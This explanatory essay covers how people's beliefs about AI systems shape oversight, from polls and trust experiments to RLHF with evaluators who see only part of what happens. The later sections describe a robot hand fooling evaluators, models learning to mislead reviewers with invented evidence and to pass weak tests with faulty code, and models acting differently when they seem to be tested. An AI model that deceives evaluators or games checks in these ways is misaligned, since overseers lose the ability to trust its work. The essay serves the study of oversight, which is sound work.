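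### Wrong explanations that survive weeks of use

Beliefs about how a system works can be harder to correct than beliefs about how often it is right.

In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) spent six weeks following eight office workers with no technical training as they used a system that predicted whether their managers were free to be interrupted. The researchers interviewed the workers about how they thought the system made its predictions and compared their accounts with how it actually made them.

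Over the six weeks, the workers dropped some of their early misconceptions about what information the system used, but the overall structure of their mental models changed little. A study of eight people can't show how common this is, and the system was far simpler than a modern language model. The study's strength is that it followed people in their daily work for weeks, while most of the experiments above lasted less than an hour.

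Bayes' rule suggests two reasons why a wrong explanation can last. First, everyday use may not distinguish it from the right one. Suppose a worker believes that a system like the one in the study reads her manager's calendar, when it really listens for voices in his office. Most of his conversations are meetings, and most of his meetings are in the calendar, so both explanations usually predict the same thing. Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations gives her no reason to prefer either. Only unusual cases would help, such as an unplanned visitor or a cancelled meeting, and she may not notice them.

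Second, she may never have thought of the right explanation. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a number that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero however strong the evidence is. If it has never occurred to her that the system can hear, she will explain its predictions in other ways. When it correctly predicts that her manager is busy during an unplanned visit, she might decide that the prediction was lucky or that he had updated his calendar. She can keep adjusting the details of her explanation for as long as she uses the system. Tullio and colleagues observed the same general pattern, but they did not test whether it occurred because users had never thought of the right explanation.

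The worker in this example would still be right about her manager most of the time. She would go wrong when conditions changed, for instance if he began taking calls from home, and by then months of correct predictions would have made her confident.

### Daily use and favourable opinions

Outside the laboratory, the people with the most direct evidence about AI are those who use it every day. In Britain they are also the least hostile to the companies that make it. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports a 2026 poll in which most Britons had a negative opinion of AI companies. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* gives the share with an unfavourable opinion by how often people use AI:

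| Use of AI | Unfavourable opinion of AI companies |
|---|---|
| Daily | 34% |
| Weekly | 52% |
| Less often | 55% |
| Used to, but stopped | 69% |
| Never | 76% |
| All adults | 59% |

Daily users were the only group in which more people had a favourable opinion (41%) than an unfavourable one. TechRadar infers that use and exposure probably have the biggest effect on what people think.

The poll can't show this, because people decide for themselves how much to use AI. Suppose half of the people who try a chatbot enjoy it from the first day, while the other half dislike it and quit. The remaining users would have a much better opinion of AI than those who quit, even though nobody had changed their mind. This account fits the figures for former users, more than two-thirds of whom have an unfavourable opinion although they too have direct evidence. People who refuse to use AI on principle,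 perhaps because of its effect on jobs or the environment, would add to the gap.

Other British surveys suggest that familiarity and worry can go together. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* describes a 2026 survey by the consultancy EY, in which the most frequent users were the most concerned about AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use it every week despite worries about privacy and trust. EY asked about matters such as control and accountability, while YouGov asked for an overall opinion of the companies. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a daily user may be pleased with the product and still want it regulated.

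Even if use did make people more favourable, their opinions would not necessarily be more accurate. The poll asked about companies, and someone who uses a chatbot to rewrite emails learns little about how its developer tests for dangerous behaviour. They are also unlikely to see rare failures. If a fault appears once in every 1,000 conversations, someone who has had 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of never having seen it. A legislator who uses a chatbot every day could reasonably become more confident that it writes good summaries, but would be wrong to treat that experience as evidence that it can safely control a power station.

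### Whether experts update

Nearly all of these findings come from lay people, and specialists might respond to evidence differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, has tested whether experts change their minds about the risks of AI.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 forecasters. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They spent months exchanging forecasts and arguments about threats to humanity, with rewards for persuading others as well as for accuracy. The institute's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), found that their views hardly converged and that they disagreed most about AI.

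*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a smaller project that brought together 22 people from opposite sides of the debate. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one.

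This doesn't prove that either side ignored the evidence. Suppose both groups saw evidence they agreed was five times as likely if the world was heading for catastrophe as if it was not. Under Bayes' rule, the concerned group would move from 20% to about 56% and the sceptics from 0.12% to about 0.6%. Both would have updated correctly, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to 55. People who start that far apart need very strong evidence, or a lot of it, before they agree.

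The institute's studies also involve a different kind of judgement from most oversight. The participants mainly exchanged arguments about events decades away, whereas an auditor can watch a system answer a question and check the result. There is some evidence that expertise can make such checkable judgements less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a statistical rule and so made worse predictions.

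## Why does good evidence about one task mislead about another?

An overseer can test a system on only a few of the tasks it will face, so she has to guess how it will do on the rest. With a human colleague, the guess is often good because people have a lifetime of experience with which abilities go together. Someone who can solve differential equations, for example, can almost certainly add fractions. AI systems don't always follow these patterns. ChatGPT passed a business school's course in operations management but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

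Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people still apply the human pattern to AI, assuming that a system has one general level of ability and that whatever is hard for people is hard for the system too. They call this "Human Projection" ("performance anthropomorphism" in an earlier version of the paper).

### A model of the mistake

In their model, an observer thinks that an agent's chance of success on a task is p(θ, δ), which rises with the agent's ability θ and falls with the task's difficulty δ. The model also assumes that success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. Designers of school exams make the same assumptions about students.

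The mistake comes from how the observer judges difficulty for an AI:

perceived difficulty = λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

An observer with a λ of 0 knows what the AI finds hard, while one with a λ of 1 judges difficulty entirely by what humans find hard.

Suppose two auditors with a λ of 1 test the same system on maths. Each thinks the system is equally likely to resemble a strong student, who solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, or a weak student, who solves 80% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. In fact, the system solves 80% of both.

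The first auditor sees the system solve a hard problem. A strong student is six times as likely to do this as a weak one, so she raises her estimate of the chance that the system is strong from 50% to 86%, and expects it to solve 95% of easy problems. The second auditor sees it fail an easy problem, which a weak student is ten times as likely to do as a strong one. He lowers his estimate to 9%, and expects the system to solve only 15% of hard problems.

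Both auditors have applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet she is too confident about easy problems and he is far too pessimistic about hard ones. More testing wouldn't fully correct either of them. Even their strong student solves only 60% of hard problems, so neither auditor has considered a system like the one they are auditing.

### What people expected of ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international maths and science test for schoolchildren. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults, recruited online, who got it wrong. In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

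In December 2023, 911 people each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Their average estimate of 80% was almost exactly right, but their estimates were too high for the easiest problems (about 90%) and too low for the hardest (about 65%).

Another 222 people estimated how a randomly chosen person had done, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT. But Dreyfuss and Raux found nearly the same slope as for ChatGPT among the most optimistic tenth of those judging a person. Participants may therefore have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at maths, rather than only partly projecting human difficulty onto AI.

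Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to a problem that people find either very easy or very hard, and revised their estimate for a different, hard problem. As the model predicts, they reacted most to successes on hard problems and failures on easy ones. The regression results imply that success on one of the hardest problems raised estimates by about 13 points more than success on one of the easiest. Failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

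### Giving an AI all the tasks or none

An observer who believes that a single ability determines how well an AI does every task has no reason to use it for some tasks and people for others. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that if she projects fully, she won't keep using the AI for only one of two kinds of task. Once she sees it beat people at one kind, she concludes that it will beat them at the other too. But she can go on refusing to use it at all, because she never sees evidence that would change her mind.

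They tested this in August 2024 with two sets of maths problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best plan was to give the AI only the hard problems. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or the AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. They then made a final decision covering ten problems of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. For the other 58, it was a "black box" that the instructions described without human terms.

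In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. Most people in both groups (55% and 73%, respectively) chose the best plan, a division of labour that a full projector could never stick to. This suggests that few people project fully after this much feedback.

The benefit of the black-box description is also less certain than these figures suggest. In an earlier sample of 309 people, it reduced the share who gave the AI everything but didn't increase the share who chose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" for the later sample.

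Trusting the AI with all of the final 20 problems would produce 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best plan and 10.1 without the AI. An overseer who gave up on this system after it made one silly mistake would do worse than one who trusted it too much, though the reverse could easily be true where errors are dangerous.

### Mistakes that look foolish

People also have a sense of which misunderstandings are reasonable, and they apply it to machines. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, matches each question to an answer from a library that people have checked, but it sometimes picks the wrong one. When users asked which car seat to buy, Dewey told one where to install the seat and another which baby food was best. Both answers were useless, but only the one about baby food seems absurd.

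Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three helpful answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot, followed by two useless ones. One group saw useless answers that a reasonable person might have given. The other saw more absurd answers that independent raters had judged equally useless. Trust fell 75% further in the second group. When offered a link to either Dewey or parenting articles, 39% of the second group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the first. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the second group used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the first, or about 6 people against 15.

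Dewey measures the similarity of texts differently from people, so an absurd answer is weak evidence of how often Dewey is right. In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers could take into account in training that some mistakes damage trust more than others. That might suit users of Dewey, but it could make an overseer's job harder. Anyone can spot an absurd answer about baby food, while a plausible but wrong answer about car seats may go unnoticed. A developer who removed only the absurd mistakes would increase trust more than the improvement in accuracy justified.

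### From one answer to other questions

Real overseers also have to generalise from one subject to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Participants recruited online estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

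For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change it. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT picked the one that did about 81% of the time. Its predictions suggest that people update more often after a wrong answer (46% of pairs) than after a right one (32%). In one example, failing a basic question about colour made people doubt that a model could answer a complex chemistry question, but passing it made little difference, as the ability model would predict.

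People's generalisations were sometimes badly wrong. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a soccer player held after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical problem. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second right.

Such failures can make a more capable model worse in practice. A benchmark uses a fixed set of questions, but users choose what to ask. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's performance in use as

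Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of use that goes to question x. Because h depends on what people believe about the model, a better model can lead people to ask it questions it can't answer.

In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. She sees that the first model is limited and gives it only the arithmetic, and it gets all 100 right. She sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, so she gives it all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, she was better off with the weaker model.

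Vafa and colleagues then scored eight real models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1, for a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely to be right than wrong. But for a user who demanded 99% confidence, it scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

That reversal is weaker evidence than it appears. The gap is small, and the beliefs came from BERT, so nobody chose which questions to give GPT-4. The scoring formula also adjusts for how many questions each model gets wrong. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on the questions it fails, and failing fewer questions barely improves the score. GPT-4's mistakes were slightly harder to foresee than Alpaca's, but a cautious user might still have encountered fewer mistakes with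 GPT-4.

### Estimating how able people think an AI is

Exam designers use item response theory to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In a simple version, the score of person i on problem set j is

x = f(a − d)

where a is the person's ability, d is the set's difficulty and f turns the difference into a score, with some random noise. Given many scores, a statistician can work backwards to estimate every a and d.

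*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to people's estimates of another person's or a machine's scores, which show how able they believe that person or machine to be. The participants were 203 crowdworkers who answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths in January 2023. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an "AI system". Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores.

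Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who got feedback revised their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person.

They noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others. A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single overall ability. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely linked across topics than a person's. Their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the AI's overall average, so they underrated it where it was strongest and overrated it where it was weakest. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

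Calling it a bias may be unfair to the participants. The researchers selected language models separately for each topic to match the AI's scores to those of the human players. It was natural to assume that a single system had answered everything, but the experiment's design made that assumption unreliable.

The experiment also seems to conflict with the idea that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks humans do. When participants thought they had done badly on a set of trivia questions, they lowered their estimates for other people but hardly at all for the AI. Perhaps this is because trivia questions give few clues to how hard they are, whereas people can easily see that high-school algebra is harder than primary-school sums.

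### Do newer systems still break the human pattern?

The systems in these experiments are several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the belief experiments with models from 2025 or 2026. People may have since learned that AI's abilities are uneven. There is newer evidence, though, about whether AI systems still fail in unexpected places.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long computer tasks and compares the results with the time a skilled person would need:

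| Time for a skilled person | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

How hard a task is for people is a useful guide here, unlike in ChatGPT's maths results, so an overseer who knows nothing else about an agent can reasonably start from it. But she would be wrong to treat short, simple tasks as safe, because agents struggled with nearly half of them. For example, a person can easily close a pop-up window that moves around the screen, but an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't do it reliably.

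A model can perform very differently even on two tasks that seem closely related. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined how well language models predict facts about people from other information in the same dataset. Accuracy varied widely from one fact to another, and expertise in the general subject didn't explain the differences. A model that predicts several known facts well may still fail on the one an official needs. Models' ratings of their own skill were also a fairly unreliable guide.

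Specialists can make the same mistake as the public. Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for human participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers resemble people's, researchers may expect it to generalise to related tasks as people would. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a case where this expectation would be wrong. Language models reproduced human behaviour in a bargaining game and in Milgram's obedience experiments, but not the "wisdom of crowds", in which the average of many people's guesses is more accurate than most individual guesses.

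### When an update makes an accurate picture false

Even an accurate understanding of where a system fails can become outdated when the developer replaces the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate version can make a human-AI team perform worse if it makes mistakes in cases where the human had learned to trust the old version.

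Suppose that in every 100 cases, a diagnostic system gets the 90 ordinary ones right and the 10 involving a rare condition wrong. A doctor who has noticed this diagnoses the rare cases herself and gets 8 right, so together they get 98 right. An update then fixes the system's errors in the rare cases but introduces 6 errors among the ordinary ones, raising its own accuracy from 90% to 94%. But the doctor still overrides it in the rare cases and trusts it in the others, so the team now gets only 92 right.

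The company could truthfully announce that its system had improved, but to protect her patients, the doctor would also need to know which cases the new version gets wrong that the old one got right.

Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes fields. They propose penalising new errors more heavily during training, which lets a developer give up some accuracy to preserve what users have learned. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts this trade-off to individual users, and the benefits varied greatly between them. A developer whose model has millions of users with different habits could find it hard to preserve what all of them have learned.

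An audit of an earlier version can also mislead a regulator, even if she never uses the system. *From Prompts to Constructs* argues that researchers need to test each model version separately, because models that differ in training data, objectives or size can behave differently on the same tasks.

### When use differs from the test

Even if the system stays the same, test results may not predict how it performs in use. Vafa and colleagues note that every benchmark score rests on the assumption that the system will face similar questions afterwards. Suppose a benefits chatbot answers 95% of simple questions and 60% of complicated ones correctly. It scores 88% on a test in which 80% of the questions are simple. If people look up the simple answers elsewhere, so that 60% of the questions it receives are complicated, its accuracy falls to 74%.

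A prompt's wording can matter as well as its subject. *From Prompts to Constructs* reports that language models are so sensitive to phrasing that results from one version of a prompt often don't carry over to another. An auditor who writes clear, complete questions may learn little about how a chatbot responds to someone who is upset and leaves out important facts.

A high score could also reflect memory more than skill if the test's questions and answers were in the model's training data. Dreyfuss and Raux reduced this risk by getting many of their maths problems directly from the organisation that runs TIMSS, because those problems were not available online.

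Finally, a system may respond to signs that someone is testing it. Transluce recently found that models tend to answer more cautiously when the user appears to work for an AI lab, though the average effect was small. An auditor can correct for an unrepresentative mix of questions by changing the mix, but if the system reacts to her, more questions of any kind won't help unless she also makes the test look like ordinary use.

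## What goes wrong when people score behaviour they see only in part?

Developers use human judgement to train AI systems as well as to test them, so an evaluator's wrong belief about what a system did can change how the system later behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare examples of a system's behaviour, and developers train a separate program, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Developers then train the system to behave in ways the reward model scores highly.

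In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught systems to play Atari games and move simulated robots by having non-experts choose between pairs of short clips. According to DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, half an hour of feedback was sometimes enough, and one simulated robot learned to do backflips. The evaluators had to be able to recognise a good backflip, but nobody had to define one.

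### The hand in front of the ball

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. Evaluators watching the video sometimes believed the hand was holding the object and rewarded the robot. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

Training strengthened whatever behaviour earned high scores, so the robot could learn to hold its hand in front of the ball without intending to deceive anyone. Doing so is probably easier than picking the ball up.

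The white lines worked because someone noticed the mistake and saw how to prevent it. Both are harder when an evaluator reads only the final report of a long programming task.

### Why the best-looking behaviour wins

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses RLHF mathematically for evaluators who see only part of what happens. It shows that training then favours the behaviour that looks best to them, whether or not it is best. On average,

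score = true value + overrating − underrating

Suppose one way of doing a task has a true value of 10, but evaluators overlook some of its merits and score it 9. Another has a true value of 8 but hides a mistake, so they score it 10. Training will favour the second method, whose score is 2 above its true value, while the better method's score is 1 below. A worse method can outscore a better one only if evaluators overrate it more, underrate it less, or both.

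The paper names two corresponding failures. In "deceptive inflation", the system raises its score by making evaluators overrate it more. A programming agent might do this by suppressing an error message. In "overjustification", the system gives up some true value so that evaluators underrate it less. The agent might spend an hour on unnecessary tests to show how careful it is. The evaluator's opinion of the work could be quite accurate, but she would have been better off if the agent had skipped the tests. The paper proves that training for the highest apparent value produces at least one of these failures, unless the behaviour that looks best is the best.

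A company could run into the same problem without any training. If it builds five models and releases the one that reviewers rate highest, it may be choosing the one whose faults are hardest to see.

### Scores for what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest keeping the mistaken scores but interpreting them according to what the evaluator believed had happened. If developers know she thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat her high score as approval of grasping and reward real grasps from then on.

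Their theory describes behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The true value of a course of action ξ is the strength of each feature multiplied by how much the human likes that feature, added up over all the features:

G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) × rᵢ

Here λᵢ(ξ) is how strongly feature i is really present, and rᵢ is how much the human likes it, which is negative if she dislikes it. But the evaluator has only a view o, such as a video, so her score depends on εᵢ(o), how strongly she believes each feature is present:

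S(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) × rᵢ

Both formulas use the same values r. An evaluator who gives a failed grasp a high score has a false belief about the robot, but what she wants hasn't changed. The developer has to infer r from her scores and then use r to calculate G.

For that, the developer needs a belief model, a formal description of what the evaluator thinks the AI did, given what she saw. Lang and Forré define it as

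M = (Ω, λ, ε, V)

where Ω is the set of features, λ gives the features that each course of action really has, and ε gives the features that the evaluator believes are present in each view. V is the set of values r that the developer considers possible before seeing any scores.

### The robot hand with two features

An evaluator might care about two features of a robot's behaviour, whether its hand has "grasped" a ball and whether it is "near" the ball. If the robot holds its hand in front of the ball without touching it, this looks like a grasp from the front, but a camera at the side shows the gap.

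| View | What really happened | What the evaluator believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | Near, not grasped | Near and grasped | 1 |
| Side | Near, not grasped | Near, not grasped | 0 |

With the front view alone, a developer who took the score at face value would conclude that hovering in front of the ball is worth 1. A developer with a belief model would know that the evaluator was scoring both features together:

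r(grasped) + r(near) = 1

A real grasp has both features, so it must be worth 1. But the value of hovering is still unknown, because the evaluator might care only about grasping or only about nearness. If she cares only about nearness, closing the robot's fingers adds no value.

From the side, the evaluator sees that the hand is near the ball but not grasping it and gives it 0, so r(near) = 0 and therefore r(grasped) = 1. The developer now knows that the evaluator places no value on hovering, even though she once gave it full marks. She didn't have to discover her mistake for the developer to learn this.

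### What the scores leave open

After the front view alone, the developer could raise the value of nearness by any amount, lower the value of grasping by the same amount, and still get a score of 1. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of all changes to the true values of behaviour that would leave every one of the evaluator's scores the same. If d is a change in her values, and G_d and S_d are the two earlier formulas with d in place of r, then

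Amb = { G_d : d ∈ V and S_d(o) = 0 for every view o }

A belief model is complete when no ambiguity remains:

Amb = {0}

One way to achieve this is to show the evaluator enough different views. The model is complete if, for every course of action, some weighted combination of her beliefs about the views matches the features that are really there:

λ(ξ) = Σ z(o) × ε(o)

The developer can then get the true value by applying the same weights z to her scores: G(ξ) = Σ z(o) × S(o). The two views of the robot hand meet this condition, because a real grasp has the features she believed she saw from the front, and hovering has the features she saw from the side.

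Background knowledge can replace some views. If the developer had known that nearness has no value in itself, the front view would have been enough.

In another example from Lang and Forré, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. She notices no vulnerabilities in any of the four, so her scores would be the same whether she hated vulnerabilities or loved them. A developer could therefore infer values that reward insecure code without contradicting her feedback. Adding a fifth piece with a vulnerability that she does notice removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the earlier one.

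Evaluators need to catch each kind of problem at least some of the time, though not every instance. If no evaluator ever recognises a particular kind of problem, collecting more scores from the same people won't reveal what they think of it, unless the developer has relevant background knowledge.

Even a complete belief model can be unreliable in practice. Suppose the developer has another misleading view instead of the side view, and it leads the evaluator to believe "grasped" at a strength of 0.9. The evaluator should score it 0.9. If she scores it 0.95 instead, the equations imply that grasping and nearness are worth 0.5 each, so the robot earns half marks for hovering. With the side view, the same 0.05 error would change each value by only 0.05.

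### When the developer doesn't know the evaluator's features

No developer has a full list of the features that a person cares about. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement. A substitute model M̂ covers the evaluator's true model M if it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that M allows:

for every r in V there is an r̂ in V̂ such that Ĝ_r̂ = G_r and Ŝ_r̂ = S_r

For example, a developer might record whether each of the robot's two fingers, left and right, touches the ball, while the evaluator thinks only in terms of "grasped" and counts contact with one finger as half a grasp. The developer can represent any value the evaluator puts on grasping by assigning half of it to each finger. The developer's model therefore covers the evaluator's, even though it has no "grasped" feature.

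The drawback of covering is that a substitute model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. From the front and side views, the developer can work out that the two fingers together are worth 1, but one finger might account for all of it, so the robot could learn to poke the ball. If the developer knows that the evaluator doesn't care which finger is which, each must be worth 0.5 and the ambiguity disappears. Lang and Forré prove that a complete covering model always leads to the right values, so the developer doesn't need to know the true model.

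In a similar example, a simulated hand presses a button on a grid of four squares. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell how far up the grid the hand is. Her feedback is still enough if the developer knows that she values a scene the same when it is mirrored or rotated, but not if the developer treats every position as different.

### Could a developer build such a model?

Lang and Forré propose using foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data, to get a covering model in practice. A foundation model produces long lists of internal numbers as it processes a video or a document. Earlier research has found that weighted sums of these numbers often correspond to concepts that people use, so the sums might serve as the developer's features.

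Under this method, the developer would first give the foundation model only what the evaluator saw, ideally so that it interprets the material as she did. The developer would then find the weights that best turn the model's internal numbers into her scores. Finally, the developer would give the model the full record of what the AI did and apply the same weights to estimate how she would have scored the behaviour if she had understood it.

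Making the foundation model reproduce the evaluator's misunderstandings is the hardest part, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative. If the evaluator only lacks information, withholding the same information from the model may be enough. But a capable model might still detect from a shadow that the robot hand is too far forward. It would then represent the hand as near the ball but not grasping it, and the evaluator's score of 1 would count in favour of hovering, which is the original mistake.

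Lang and Forré suggest that the developer could deal with this by instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They acknowledge that instructions may change what a model writes without changing its internal numbers. An earlier version may have blind spots, but there is little reason to expect them to match human ones. For instance, in the maths tests by Dreyfuss and Raux, ChatGPT's mistakes were almost unrelated to which problems people found hard.

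The proposal also depends on a foundation model that correctly represents the full record. Lang and Forré's method needs the right information to be somewhere in the model's internal representations, but nobody has to know where it is, and the model doesn't have to report it honestly. This partly answers the objection that a developer with such a model should simply ask it whether the hand grasped the ball and tell the evaluator. The method could be useful if developers can't trust a model's answers about another AI's work.

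A developer may also explain away feedback that the evaluator meant. If the evaluator likes to see the hand near the ball, perhaps as a first step towards grasping, a developer who assumes she was fooled will attribute her score to the wrong feature. A wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs can then replace her judgement with the developer's guess about it.

The 2025 paper is entirely theoretical. It suggests first testing the proposal with simulated evaluators, whose beliefs researchers can set exactly, and comparing the results with ordinary RLHF. Success there wouldn't show that anyone can model a real person's beliefs well enough.

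### An experiment with real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human feedback makes people worse at judging its work. They recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python.

The readers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for the answer it had chosen. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF.

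For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from users' general preferences between chatbot answers. The last two columns cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task | Wrong judgements before RLHF | Wrong judgements after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
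|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin, which would be wrong half the time. Training increased the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. The students who evaluated programs spent slightly longer on those written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

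In the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. One reader accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

The programming result shows how a model can learn to pass a partial check without solving the problem. In a pilot study, students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official tests for each problem. After this training, some faulty programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The programs were also harder to read, which made the students more dependent on their tests. In Lang and Forré's terms, the students believed the programs had a feature, correctness, that was missing. A belief model might be unusually easy to build here, because the developer would have a record of which tests each student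 ran.

### Whether ordinary training was to blame

Wen and colleagues attributed their results to a standard training process. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of those results (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

In the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could not check answers against it. During training, the language model was given only the beginning of the passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check these shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct. When the researchers ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the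 same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the general-preferences version with full passages, a newer language model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn the right answers, but the older model or its instructions must also have contributed to that pattern.

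According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators work under similar limits. This fairly describes a person with three minutes and a long passage. It is harder to accept as a description of standard training, because the published paper didn't mention that the reward model was not given the passage, and a developer who wanted correct answers would normally try to provide it.

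The critique covers only one of the three versions in detail and doesn't repeat the study with human evaluators. For the programming task, it reports that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a strict length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but it doesn't test how much these problems affected the result. The programming result may therefore be more robust than the reading results, although it comes from only ten students.

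Evaluators with relevant skills, and money at stake for correct judgements, approved more wrong answers from one version of a model than from another. That finding holds whatever caused the models to write as they did. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces models whose errors are harder to catch, and both language models in it were small and are now several generations old.

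Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid evaluators. Users often rate an answer before they have acted on it, so they may have even less information than a reader given the passage and three minutes.

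## How do beliefs about an AI system change oversight decisions?

Beliefs about an AI system affect whether people use it at all, as when people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes stopped choosing it. They also affect how closely people check a system they do use. Checking takes time, so an overseer has to decide when it is worthwhile. One simple rule is to check an output when

p × L > c

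Here p is the chance she gives to the output being wrong, L is the cost of missing an error and c is the cost of checking. If a missed error costs 100, a check costs 5 and checks catch every error, she should check whenever she puts the chance of an error above 5%. Her belief may be wrong, though, with these results:

| Error rate she believes | True error rate | What she does | Average cost per output | Lowest possible cost | Waste |
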